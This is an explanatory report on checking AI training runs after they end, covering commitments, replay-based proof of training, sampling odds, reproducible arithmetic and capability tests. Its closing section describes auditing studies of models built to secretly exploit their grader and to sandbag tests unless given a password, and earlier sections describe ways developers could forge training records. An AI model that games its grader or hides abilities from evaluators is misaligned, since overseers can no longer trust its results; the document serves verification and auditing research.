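# Verifying AI training runs after they finish: what more compute and data reveal, and the cost of late detection

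## What is checked after a training run, and how this differs from earlier checks

Verification of AI training means checking whether a company or state followed agreed rules, which may be set out in a law, contract or treaty, when it trained an AI model. A check can take place before training starts, while it runs, or after it has finished, and the timing determines what evidence the checkers have and what they can still prevent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on agreements between states, compares the three. According to the report, checks after training have more data and computing power available than the other two, but their key disadvantage is that a developer can complete a forbidden run before anyone catches it.

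The developer here is the company or state that trains the model and has to show that it kept the rules. The verifier is the party that checks. Much of the literature uses "Prover" and "Verifier", terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential design for such checks, assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. On that assumption, the verifier has to make discovery likely, even if it cannot make a breach impossible.

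### How a model is trained

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random or come from an earlier model, and training improves them by repeating the same step many times. In each step, the computers run the model on a batch of examples and measure how wrong its outputs are. They then compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498.

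Shavit describes a large run as repeating this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. The weights do not all fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice, called a shard.

Most of what a training step produces is of no use to the developer afterwards. Training discards the gradients and the activations (the intermediate values inside the model while it processes a batch), and overwrites the old weights with the new ones. Nobody can examine this transient state later unless someone saved it. Developers do save checkpoints at intervals. These are copies of the weights, usually with the optimizer's running summary of past gradients, from which training can resume. A single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

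Training also comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which the developer can assemble and order beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training data are then largely the model's own attempts, which do not exist until the run is under way. For verification, Shavit suggests that developers commit on record to their training data before they start, but concedes that it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning of this kind.

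### Rules, plans and transcripts

Four kinds of rule recur. A compute limit caps the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to produce a model. A data rule bans certain training material, such as data that would help a model design biological or chemical weapons. A method rule bans a way of training, such as Harack and colleagues' example of reinforcement learning that produces agents able to plan over long time horizons. A capability limit bars the trained model from scoring above an agreed level on an agreed test. Negotiators can also combine these rules. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than X operations of reinforcement learning for writing code may not exceed score Y on benchmark Z.

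A verifier can judge compute, data and method from documents, provided the documents are true, because these are inputs to training. Capability is harder to judge. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that extrapolating from smaller models did not reliably predict what a larger one could do, so the verifier needs an actual model to test. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with any such rule does not show that the rule suits the danger in question. For example, a verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model's training stayed under X operations without establishing that X was the right limit.

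The documents are of two sorts. A training plan, as Harack and colleagues define it, contains the data, the algorithms, the settings ("hyperparameters") and the starting weights, or else a verifiable source of randomness for generating them. Anyone who holds the complete plan should be able to produce nearly the same model, with small differences from hardware noise. A training transcript is the record of what the developer actually did. Shavit writes it as

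T = {M, D, W},

where M stands for the settings, including the random seed, D for the data batches in the order of their use, and W for the checkpoints saved along the way. Harack and colleagues define the transcript more generously, as the complete record, with gradients or activations included where the training technique calls for it. They also doubt that storing the most short-lived of this material is always feasible, so Shavit's version is the more realistic one to have in mind.

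A transcript alone doesn't prove how a model was trained, because a developer who trained on banned data could submit a transcript that omits that data. The verifier therefore also wants a proof of training, which is evidence sufficient to show that this transcript produced this model. The main candidate is replay, in which the verifier reruns short stretches of the training and checks whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

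Harack and colleagues combine three checks. An assessment of the plan shows that the declared inputs obey the rules, the proof of training shows that those inputs produced the model, and tests of the model show what it can do. The proof of training is important because without it a developer could present a compliant plan alongside a model produced some other way.

Even with all three in place, the verifier has learned about only one declared run. Auditing its transcript cannot by itself rule out undeclared runs, so Baker and colleagues treat ruling them out as a separate task. This requires accounting for the chips in known data centres and making sure that no hidden data centres exist.

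### Hashes and commitments

Developers want to keep their data, code and weights secret, and verifiers worry that developers will falsify the training record before showing it. Cryptography can partly address both concerns with little computation.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file that matches it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters whether the input is the word "hello" or a checkpoint of several terabytes. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

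A commitment uses such a string to fix a record now and reveal it later. Suppose a rule allows reinforcement learning to make up at most 20% of all training steps. In January the developer writes its true figure, 30%, in a file and sends the verifier the file's hash. In June the verifier asks to see the file. If the developer presents a file that says 18%, its hash will not match the one sent in January. However, the verifier could have discovered the true figure in January by hashing every whole percentage and comparing the results with the developer's hash. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveal that string in June along with the figure.

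Commitments also let the developer avoid revealing everything. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer commits to many pieces of data separately and the verifier then picks a small fraction to open. Suppose ten of 1,000 data files contain banned material. If the verifier opens 100 at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and the other 900 files stay closed. This works only if the verifier chooses after the developer has committed, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could keep banned material out of those 100 files.

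A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the commitment, but it doesn't show that the contents are true. The developer in the example could have written 18% in January, and everything would still have matched in June. Checking whether the record is true requires other evidence, such as replay.

### Before, during and after

In Harack and colleagues' scheme, evidence the verifier can see before training remains available during training. Evidence available during training can also remain available afterwards, with some exceptions.

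| | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Training plan; arrangement of the hardware | Transcript so far; performance of intermediate models; possibly transient state such as gradients | Final model and its performance; proof of training |
| Rules within reach | Compute, data and method, as declared | The same, plus capabilities as they emerge | In theory, all rules on the plan, the process and the final model |
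| What the verifier can still prevent | The whole run | The rest of the run | Later use or spread of the model |

A check before training can work like a permit. In one version, which Harack and colleagues call greenlighting, the training hardware starts out locked. The developer brings its plan to a facility that both sides have inspected, and the verifier examines the plan there. If the plan complies, a licence unlocks the hardware. A forbidden plan never runs, which is a large advantage. But the verifier has not seen any model, even an early one, so it doesn't know what the training will produce.

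Checks during training fill part of that gap. The verifier can test intermediate models, and the run can stop if a dangerous ability appears. The verifier may also see gradient updates before they are lost. But the tests have to run many times, so each must be quick, use little compute, and probably be fully automatic. Running them on the training machines gives the developer a better chance of extracting the verifier's secret questions, while running them at a separate secure site means repeatedly transferring large files, which slows development.

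Harack and colleagues write that verification after training "can leverage more data and computing resources than the earlier phases". In theory, it can check compliance with rules about the plan, the training process and the final model. The only data it may lack are the structures that training uses but does not keep. The one key disadvantage is that, if verification happens *only* after training, the developer could finish a noncompliant run before the verifier catches it.

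The verifier has "more data" because evidence accumulates during the run, but this helps only if the developer kept the transcript honestly. The report gives no figure for "more computing resources". More are probably available because, unlike in the middle phase, no expensive cluster stands idle while the verifier works, and a test that runs once on a final model can use far more computing power than one that has to run at every checkpoint. Thequalifier "in theory" matters because Shavit, on whose ideas the proof of training rests, wrote that the existing methods were heuristic and that provably secure ones had yet to be found.

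How harmful late detection is depends on the model. Shavit notes that once a forbidden run has produced a set of weights, people can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so a correct finding may come too late to undo anything. Harack and colleagues are less concerned, observing that developers may want some delay and that verification schemes are rarely meant to be perfect. States could start with checks after training and gradually add checks on earlier phases.

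Harack and colleagues assume verified computing infrastructure in every phase, meaning hardware about which the verifier has reason to believe the developer's claims. A check after training can run on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both parties have inspected and accept for handling secret material, but the record being checked still comes from the developer's own data centre.

### Four moments

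"After training" says when the verifier looks, and leaves open when the developer put anything on record. Harack and colleagues separate four moments:

1. The developer carries out the rule (or fails to).
2. The developer gives the verifier a commitment about what it did.
3. The verifier is able to check the claim.
4. Enforcement follows, if there is something to enforce.

The gap between an activity and its check may have a technical cause, such as a check that is too slow to keep up with the activity. It may also be a political choice. Verifiers generally want short gaps, which leave less time for undetected violations. Developers often prefer longer gaps, which they can get through escrow, by committing to records now and opening them later. Sometimes both sides want short gaps, because quick rounds of checking can make cooperation sturdier.

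A hypothetical timetable shows why it helps to distinguish when a breach occurs, when the run ends, when the developer commits to its transcript, when the verifier discovers the breach, and when a penalty follows. A run starts on 1 March, with banned data in its first batch, and ends on 1 June. The developer commits to its transcript on 2 June, the verifier discovers the banned data on 1 July, and a penalty follows in September. The verifier takes a month to find the data after the commitment, but the detection delay, measured from the breach to its discovery, is four months. The developer has the finished model for the last of those months.

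The second moment, when the developer commits, can also move independently of the third, when the verifier checks. In the timetable, the developer had three months to prepare a false transcript before committing to anything. Shavit proposes that developers commit to settings and data batches at the start, before they know what weights the run will pass through, so they cannot tailor a false record to fit those weights. The verifier can still do all its checking after the run.

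*OVIG*, a research protocol from June 2026, illustrates the whole sequence. The owner of a model pays an outside provider to train it and publishes the full task, including the starting model, the data and how often the provider must save its state. The provider trains the model, keeps the saved states, and posts commitments to the training process and the final model. A committee then replays stretches of the training, which are selected at random after the commitments are posted. If any stretch fails, the provider does not get paid. Both sides accept this penalty beforehand in a commercial setting, but a treaty between states would rarely have such an automatic penalty. For this reason, Baker and colleagues keep verification and enforcement separate. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear agreements but mainly refers apparent breaches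 to states, primarily through the UN Security Council.

### What exists and what is proposed

Existing rules on AI training rely mostly on developers' own reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States had reporting thresholds under a 2023 executive order, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing before release. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous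 capabilities to the government.

Even less is checked between states. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither comes with any verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Experts from both countries are still exploring what might be possible, as Shih, Song and colleagues did that November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

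*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates eight proposals for international agreements. By its count, four include approval before training, and five include some audit of declared runs afterwards, through proof of training, replay or both.

The parts that such an audit would need are at very different stages of development. Hash functions and digital signatures are already in everyday use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), physical inspection of data centres could begin immediately if governments granted access. However, counting chips does not show what they computed. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used.

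Some working software exists at small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records signed hashes while running a training job submitted by an engineer. A verifier can later check the files against those hashes. The prototype handles simple prediction tasks on tables and images, which are far simpler than training a frontier language model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would capture a large cluster's network traffic for later verification.

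Proof of training that would hold up between states is still unfinished. Ansari places it among the least mature mechanisms and among those that treaties most need. Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters have yet to be built, and that designing tests to catch data and code meant to fool a partial replay is an open research problem. Estimates of how long this work will take differ widely. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For checks built into hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reported expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

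## Rerunning parts of a finished run

Replay is possible because the same starting weights, data and settings produce nearly the same new weights each time a training step is run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had commercial disputes in mind, such as two companies each claiming to have trained the same model, but later schemes for checking what a developer trained on build on their method.

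### How one replay works

In outline, the developer and the verifier go through these steps:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps during the run. Afterwards it hands over the transcript, or commitments to the parts it wants to keep closed for now.
2. The verifier checks where the run began. If the developer declares random starting weights, a statistical test shows whether they fit the declared distribution. If the run started from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own. Otherwise a developer could do the forbidden training first and declare only what came after it.
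3. The verifier picks a segment, which is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The developer opens the data batches for that segment, and the verifier checks their hashes against the commitments.
5. The verifier loads the first checkpoint and trains for k steps on those batches, in the declared order and with the declared settings.
6. The verifier measures how far its own weights are from the developer's second checkpoint. If the distance is above an agreed tolerance, the segment fails.

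Some tolerance is necessary because even honest replays rarely match exactly. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, measured the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If W₁ and W₂ are the developer's two checkpoints and W′ is the verifier's result, then

error = ‖W′ − W₂‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for ordinary straight-line distance. Take a toy model with two weights. The developer's checkpoints are (0.500, 0.200) and (0.530, 0.240), so the weights moved by 0.05. If the verifier's replay ends at (0.5301, 0.2400), the error is about 0.002, and hardware noise could easily explain it. Now suppose that the developer really used other data, and that the declared data lead to (0.540, 0.170). The replay has moved just as far, but in a different direction, and the error is 1.41.

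The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in an honest rerun and smaller than the error a breach would cause. Jia and colleagues advise the parties to calibrate it before checking starts, because the noise depends on the chips, model, data, settings and segment length.

### Why the verifier works in pieces

Even a verifier with enough computing power to rerun the whole training can't check it by comparing only the final weights, because small differences in one step feed into the next and grow. Jia and colleagues measured this effect on two image classifiers. They scaled the error so that 1 meant the distance between two models trained independently, with different starting weights and data order. After a single step, the error was 0.001 for the smaller classifier and 0.002 for the larger one. After a complete run, it was 0.96 and 0.82, so an honest repeat with the same starting weights,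 batches and settings ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model.

The software's "deterministic" mode reduced the error for the smaller classifier to 0.57 and made no difference for the larger one. Replaying the run in segments does solve the problem, because each replay starts from weights that the developer saved. The developer doesn't have to save weights at every step. In these experiments, saving them once per pass through the data (every 390 steps) kept the error well below that of a complete rerun.

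The verifier could replay every segment separately and compare each one with the original. But Choi and colleagues point out that if this became routine, a government would need to spend as much on computing for its audits as all AI developers together spend on training. In practice, the verifier has to choose a sample of segments.

### How many segments to replay

Call a segment false if the declared data and settings would not have led from its first checkpoint to its second. Suppose that a share q of all segments is false, and that a replay always exposes a false one. A segment picked at random is then honest with probability 1 − q, and n random picks are all honest with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

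1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments (1%) are false, a verifier who replays 299 segments chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95%, chance of catching the developer while repeating only 3% of the training. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 3%.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 299 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Share of the run repeated |
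|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95% | 299 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | 95% |

(The formula allows the same segment to come up twice. A real verifier would avoid that, which hardly matters in the upper rows but reduces the work in the lower two, so the figures there take it into account.)

The number of replays needed depends on the share of segments that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of segments. If the developer saved checkpoints a hundred times as often, the run would have a million short segments instead of 10,000. If 1% of them were false, 299 replays would still find at least one with 95% probability, while repeating only 0.03% of the training. But at 5 terabytes each, the checkpoints would take up 5,000 petabytes instead of 50.

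More computing power helps greatly against a breach that affects many segments of the training run, but much less against one confined to a few. Doubling the number of replays from 299 to 598 cuts the chance of missing a 1% breach from 5% to about 0.25%, but raises the chance of finding the single false segment only from 3% to 6%. Extra machines shorten the check in either case, because each segment has its own saved starting point and the verifier can replay many at once. If the original run took 100 days, replaying 299 segments would take about three days on a cluster of the same size, or a month on one a tenth as large.

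How easily replays catch a violation depends on which rule the verifier is checking. Suppose a developer used 10% more compute than it declared. If it spread the extra training over the whole run, almost any replay will expose it. If it packed the extra training into one segment, that segment contains a thousand segments' worth of additional training, and the weights will probably change by a suspicious amount. Violations of data rules are harder to catch. In a run on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), each of the 10,000 segments covers a billion tokens. A developer could put a very large collection of banned text into a single segment, and 299 random replays would have a 97% chance of missing it.

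The calculation also assumes that replay detects every false segment that is replayed. If it detected only half of them, 299 replays would catch the 1% breach 78% of the time, and the verifier would need 598 replays to reach 95% again.

### Deciding where to look

In each pass through the data, Jia and colleagues' verifier replayed the segments in which the weights had moved furthest, rather than a random selection. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, and that someone who fakes a transcript with little computation will probably leave a large jump somewhere. They also argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as honest training.

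Other researchers soon produced forgeries that took less compute than this. Some of the scheme's assumptions were wrong. The statistical test of the starting weights was too loose to show that they were random. A transcript could replay correctly without recording the actual run, because different sets of data can lead to the same final weights. A verifier with only enough compute to retrain a tiny part of the run left most of the checkpoints unexamined, so a developer could falsify a modest share of them and probably go undetected.

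Choi and colleagues tried to fix this. They also had a more demanding goal than Jia and colleagues, who wanted to show that a developer had done the work of training a model. Choi and colleagues wanted to show which data the developer had used, even if it was willing to spend more on deception than on training.

The first repair derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a random seed. Public procedures then turn the seed into the starting weights and a shuffled data order. Changing a single character in one document later would change the seed and the whole order, so a false dataset would come with an order that doesn't fit the saved checkpoints. The developer therefore has to settle on its dataset before the first training step,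 even if it sends the verifier nothing until the end. This gives a check after training some of the benefit of an early commitment. The method only works when the dataset exists before training, which rules out reinforcement learning.

The second repair is a test that takes little enough compute for the verifier to run it on every segment. Language models do unusually well on text they have just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage with a memorisation score, which is the model's average error on held-out text minus its error on the item in question. If the average error on held-out text is 3.2 and the error on a particular document is 2.9, the score is 0.3. If the developer really trained on the data in a segment, the score for that data should jump at the next checkpoint. The verifier can check this by running the model on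 a small sample of the data, with no retraining.

They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. Sampling 1% of each segment's data was enough, and the new tests together used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Encouragingly, the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, but it weakened towards the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

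The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, checkpoints that no training had produced, and cases in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. To detect undeclared extra data, the verifier can measure how far the weights moved, since it can't test whether the model remembers a document that the verifier has never seen. In the experiments, the movement stood out when a segment secretly contained 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code in a run on web pages).

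A verifier can then replay the segments that look suspicious. If a single false segment among 10,000 leaves a detectable trace, its chance of going undetected falls considerably from 97%. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments may leave no such trace. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect additions on the scale of a copyright violation or a hidden backdoor (a trained-in response to a secret trigger). A small but potent set of banned documents on weapons would presumably be just as hard to find.

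They reported that their defences beat every attack published by then, but called them an opening proposal, without proof. Two years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed the basic weakness of schemes based on retraining, that a forged record can pass the retraining test. In their own scheme, the verifier constructs artificial data that would push the weights along the recorded path, then trains new models on those data. The new models do well on genuine test data if the record is honest and badly if it is forged. The scheme held up against attacks that had broken its predecessors. However, it was designed for ownership disputes and treats the record with the best score as the honest one, whereas a verifier checking one developer's compliance has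 no rival record to compare.

### Why honest runs differ

Any tolerance leaves a developer some room to cheat within it. If honest replays agreed to the last bit, the tolerance could be zero.

They disagree because computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 0.000001 gives 0.000001. Training involves a huge number of such sums, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits each one among thousands of parallel threads.

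Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why the same computation can give different results on different types of GPU. GPU types differ in their number of computing units, so they divide the same sum differently. They also differ in memory layout and delays, which affect which part of the sum finishes first. With the right settings, each of the three GPU types tested gave identical results from run to run, but results still differed between types. This could easily come up in practice, because the trusted clusters proposed for replay are separate from the developer's data centre and may contain different chips.

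To get matching results from different chips, the developer and the verifier can both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Most of the disagreement between chips is in the last few digits, so rounding removes it. Rounding can fail when a value is almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. If one chip gets 0.4999 and the other 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1, and the runs diverge. So the developer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

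With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on all three GPU types, both when training an image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. The verifier had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, so it didn't need almost all of the log entries, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need. A dishonest developer could choose rounding directions that suit it. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little power, because every choice still leads to a model that the declared data and settings could have produced.

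### The price of exact repetition

Much of the recent work drops the logs and instead makes the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The overhead depends mostly on whether results must match on only one type of chip or on all types.

On a single type of chip, making training exactly repeatable slows it moderately, and the slowdown is shrinking. Qiang and colleagues write that companies are increasingly adopting exactly repeatable training as standard practice because it helps them find out why a run has gone wrong. The largest slowdown is in attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to each other; other operations slow down little. In one widely used implementation, fixing the order in which numbers are added slows the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging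 the work so that fewer parts of the chip sit idle.

Progress has been similar for running a finished model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early set of repeatable routines reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version by about 34%. Developers have since extended the approach to reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that exact repetition of large models is now a solvable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

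Getting the same bits from different kinds of chip takes longer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations on any supported GPU. Training a language model of about a billion weights with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. The library handled only one GPU at a time and only 32-bit arithmetic.

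Their company, Gensyn, later extended the method to a cluster. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits. Besides fixing the arithmetic, they had to make the order of the data independent of the number of machines and derive each random number from the seed and the number's position alone. Chips differ in how they treat extremely small numbers, so every chip had to treat them the way the least capable one does. Adding numbers in a fixed order also slowed the computation somewhat.

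The slowdowns measured with RepOps suggest that a trusted cluster should use the same type of chip as the developer's data centre and divide the work in the same way. The parties could then make the run repeatable only for that chip and that division of work, which would slow it less than making it repeatable across different hardware.

Exact repetition removes the need for a tolerance, but the verifier still has to rerun the right segment. Donaghy and colleagues deal with this by publishing all the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can check different steps and together cover the whole run. A developer with secrets to protect can't invite volunteers, so the verifier would have to do all the work on a trusted cluster, and checking the whole run would take at least as much compute as the original training.

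### Settling a disagreement

If a replay fails, the developer may insist that the verifier made the mistake. Other governments may be unable to tell who is right, and few could repeat the training themselves. If the training can be repeated exactly, the two sides can settle the dispute with little computation by comparing short hashes to find the first point where they differ.

In Verde, the protocol that Arun and colleagues built on RepOps, two parties carry out the same training and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement between them. Suppose the run has 10,000 steps and each side has saved 100 checkpoints. Both send the referee hashes of their checkpoints. If the first 41 match and the 42nd does not, the disagreement began in the 100 steps between those two checkpoints. Both sides repeat these steps, recording a hash after each one, and the referee finds the first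 step on which they differ. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, until the referee reaches one where both sides agree on the inputs but not the output. The referee carries out that operation itself to see which side was wrong.

With 100 checkpoints per round, each side repeats less than 1.1% of the training during the dispute. Using 20 checkpoints raises that limit to 6% but cuts storage to a fifth, from a few terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

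Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search, in which the auditor and the developer repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of the run. They stress that this holds both sides to account, since an auditor who accuses a developer of cheating has to show a judge where the runs diverged.

The referee does little work, but someone has to do the second run, so Verde at least doubles the total compute used for training, before counting the slower arithmetic. It guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both cheat, the referee may accept a false result, and if both cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. A treaty verifier could use less compute by replaying randomly chosen segments and using Verde's search only inside a segment that failed.

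### Living with small differences

In *OVIG*, the 2026 protocol for outsourced training, committee members replay randomly chosen intervals on their own hardware and vote. The protocol doesn't require replays to match the original run exactly, and it doesn't search for the disputed step.

Its main change is that committee members compare gradients instead of measuring a single overall distance between weights, which can hide a change that affects only a few of them. At the end of an interval, each member has its own weights and the provider's. It computes the gradient for both on the same batch of data and compares the two gradients weight by weight, which is meant to reveal such changes. Before the job starts, honest replays on different GPUs (ten models in the experiments) show how large these differences normally get. The committee rejects an interval that goes beyond this boundary, which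 the designers widened threefold for safety.

The advantage of comparing gradients, as OVIG does, instead of weights is clearest over long intervals. OVIG's designers tried to steer a 4-billion-weight language model towards chosen wrong answers while staying just within the tolerance. When the verifier compared weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, the manipulation never worked with intervals of one step, but it worked 31% of the time at 400 steps and every time at 2,000. Honest drift accumulates over a longer interval, so the tolerance has to be wider. When the verifier compared gradients, the manipulation failed at every interval length. A memorisation test in the style of Choi and colleagues, used without replay, missed 86% of the attempts. The designers tested their own versions of the rival methods, so the comparison may favour OVIG somewhat.

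If the tolerance is too tight, honest training can fail the test, and a false alarm becomes more likely with each segment replayed. Before the designers widened the boundary, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed. A verifier who replays 299 honest segments, each with a 0.4% chance of failing, has a 70% chance of making at least one false accusation. With the wider boundary, no honest interval failed in the attack experiments, although up to 1.1% did when the designers reused a boundary from one dataset on another. An international verifier would probably want a second replay, on different hardware, before accusing anyone.

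OVIG's measured overhead is low. In a million-step fine-tuning job split into 2,000-step intervals, checking 5% of the intervals with a five-member committee added 14.3% to the computation. Checking 1% added 3.1%, and checking 15% added 42.4%. Saving evidence once per interval instead of at every step reduced storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. However, the job updated only about 25 million of the model's weights, so pretraining a frontier model would be a much harder test. OVIG also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state or keep the data private during an audit.

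If the committee replays 5% of the intervals, or 25 of 500, a provider that cheats in just one has a 95% chance of escaping. OVIG compensates with a deposit that the provider loses if it is caught. The designers calculate that a deposit of about $490 makes cheating unprofitable for this job, rising to about $2,440 if the committee checks only 1% of the intervals. A state that breaks an AI agreement has usually put down no deposit, and what it gains may be worth far more than a training fee. A 5% chance of discovery is unlikely to deter it much, so a verifier would have to replay a far larger share of the run or have other evidence of where to look.

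## Testing the finished model with more compute, data and time

Replay can show how a developer produced a model, but a rule that limits a model's capabilities also requires tests of the model itself. Baker and colleagues argue that under any rule, much of the verifier's task is to find out which models, data and code the developer used, then run the desired tests on them. Once training has ended, the models, data and code no longer change, and the verifier can run tests that would have delayed training.

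### Why tests during training stay small

A week-long test has to run only once if the verifier waits until training ends. Suppose instead that the verifier tests a checkpoint every day of a 100-day run. Pausing training for an hour per test adds about four days, but pausing for a week per test stretches the run to more than two years. The verifier could copy the checkpoints to other machines and let training continue, but it would then have seven week-long tests running at once, and each result would arrive a week after its checkpoint.

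More compute also lets the verifier repeat a test. Suppose a model succeeds in only 1% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer system. That is still dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Ten attempts have only a 10% chance of revealing the ability, while 300 have a 95% chance. If the model has to work alone with software tools for several hours on each attempt, the verifier could not run 300 attempts at every checkpoint.

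Tests that rely on people are slower still. The automatic tests that Harack and colleagues expect during training tend to use questions that a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. Some abilities show up only when experts spend a long time working with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results of one such test from the system card (the developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and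 analysing data, but a poor judge of which technical details mattered. A multiple-choice test probably could not have shown both.

### What auditors find with different access

Researchers have measured how much access to a model helps by using auditing games, in which one group builds a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the automatic grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The experiment used one model, and only one team had limited access, so it at best suggests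 that a verifier who arrives after training is more likely to find a hidden flaw if they can examine everything.

A developer trying to get around a capability limit would hide an ability instead of an aim. It could train the model to deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call "sandbagging", unless the prompt contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging. The study came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partners.

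One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password, and the other three were honest. A second team of three or four auditors had to work out which models were dishonest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models (train them a little further). To win, they had to assign a probability of underperformance of at least 90% to both dishonest models and at most 50% to each honest one.

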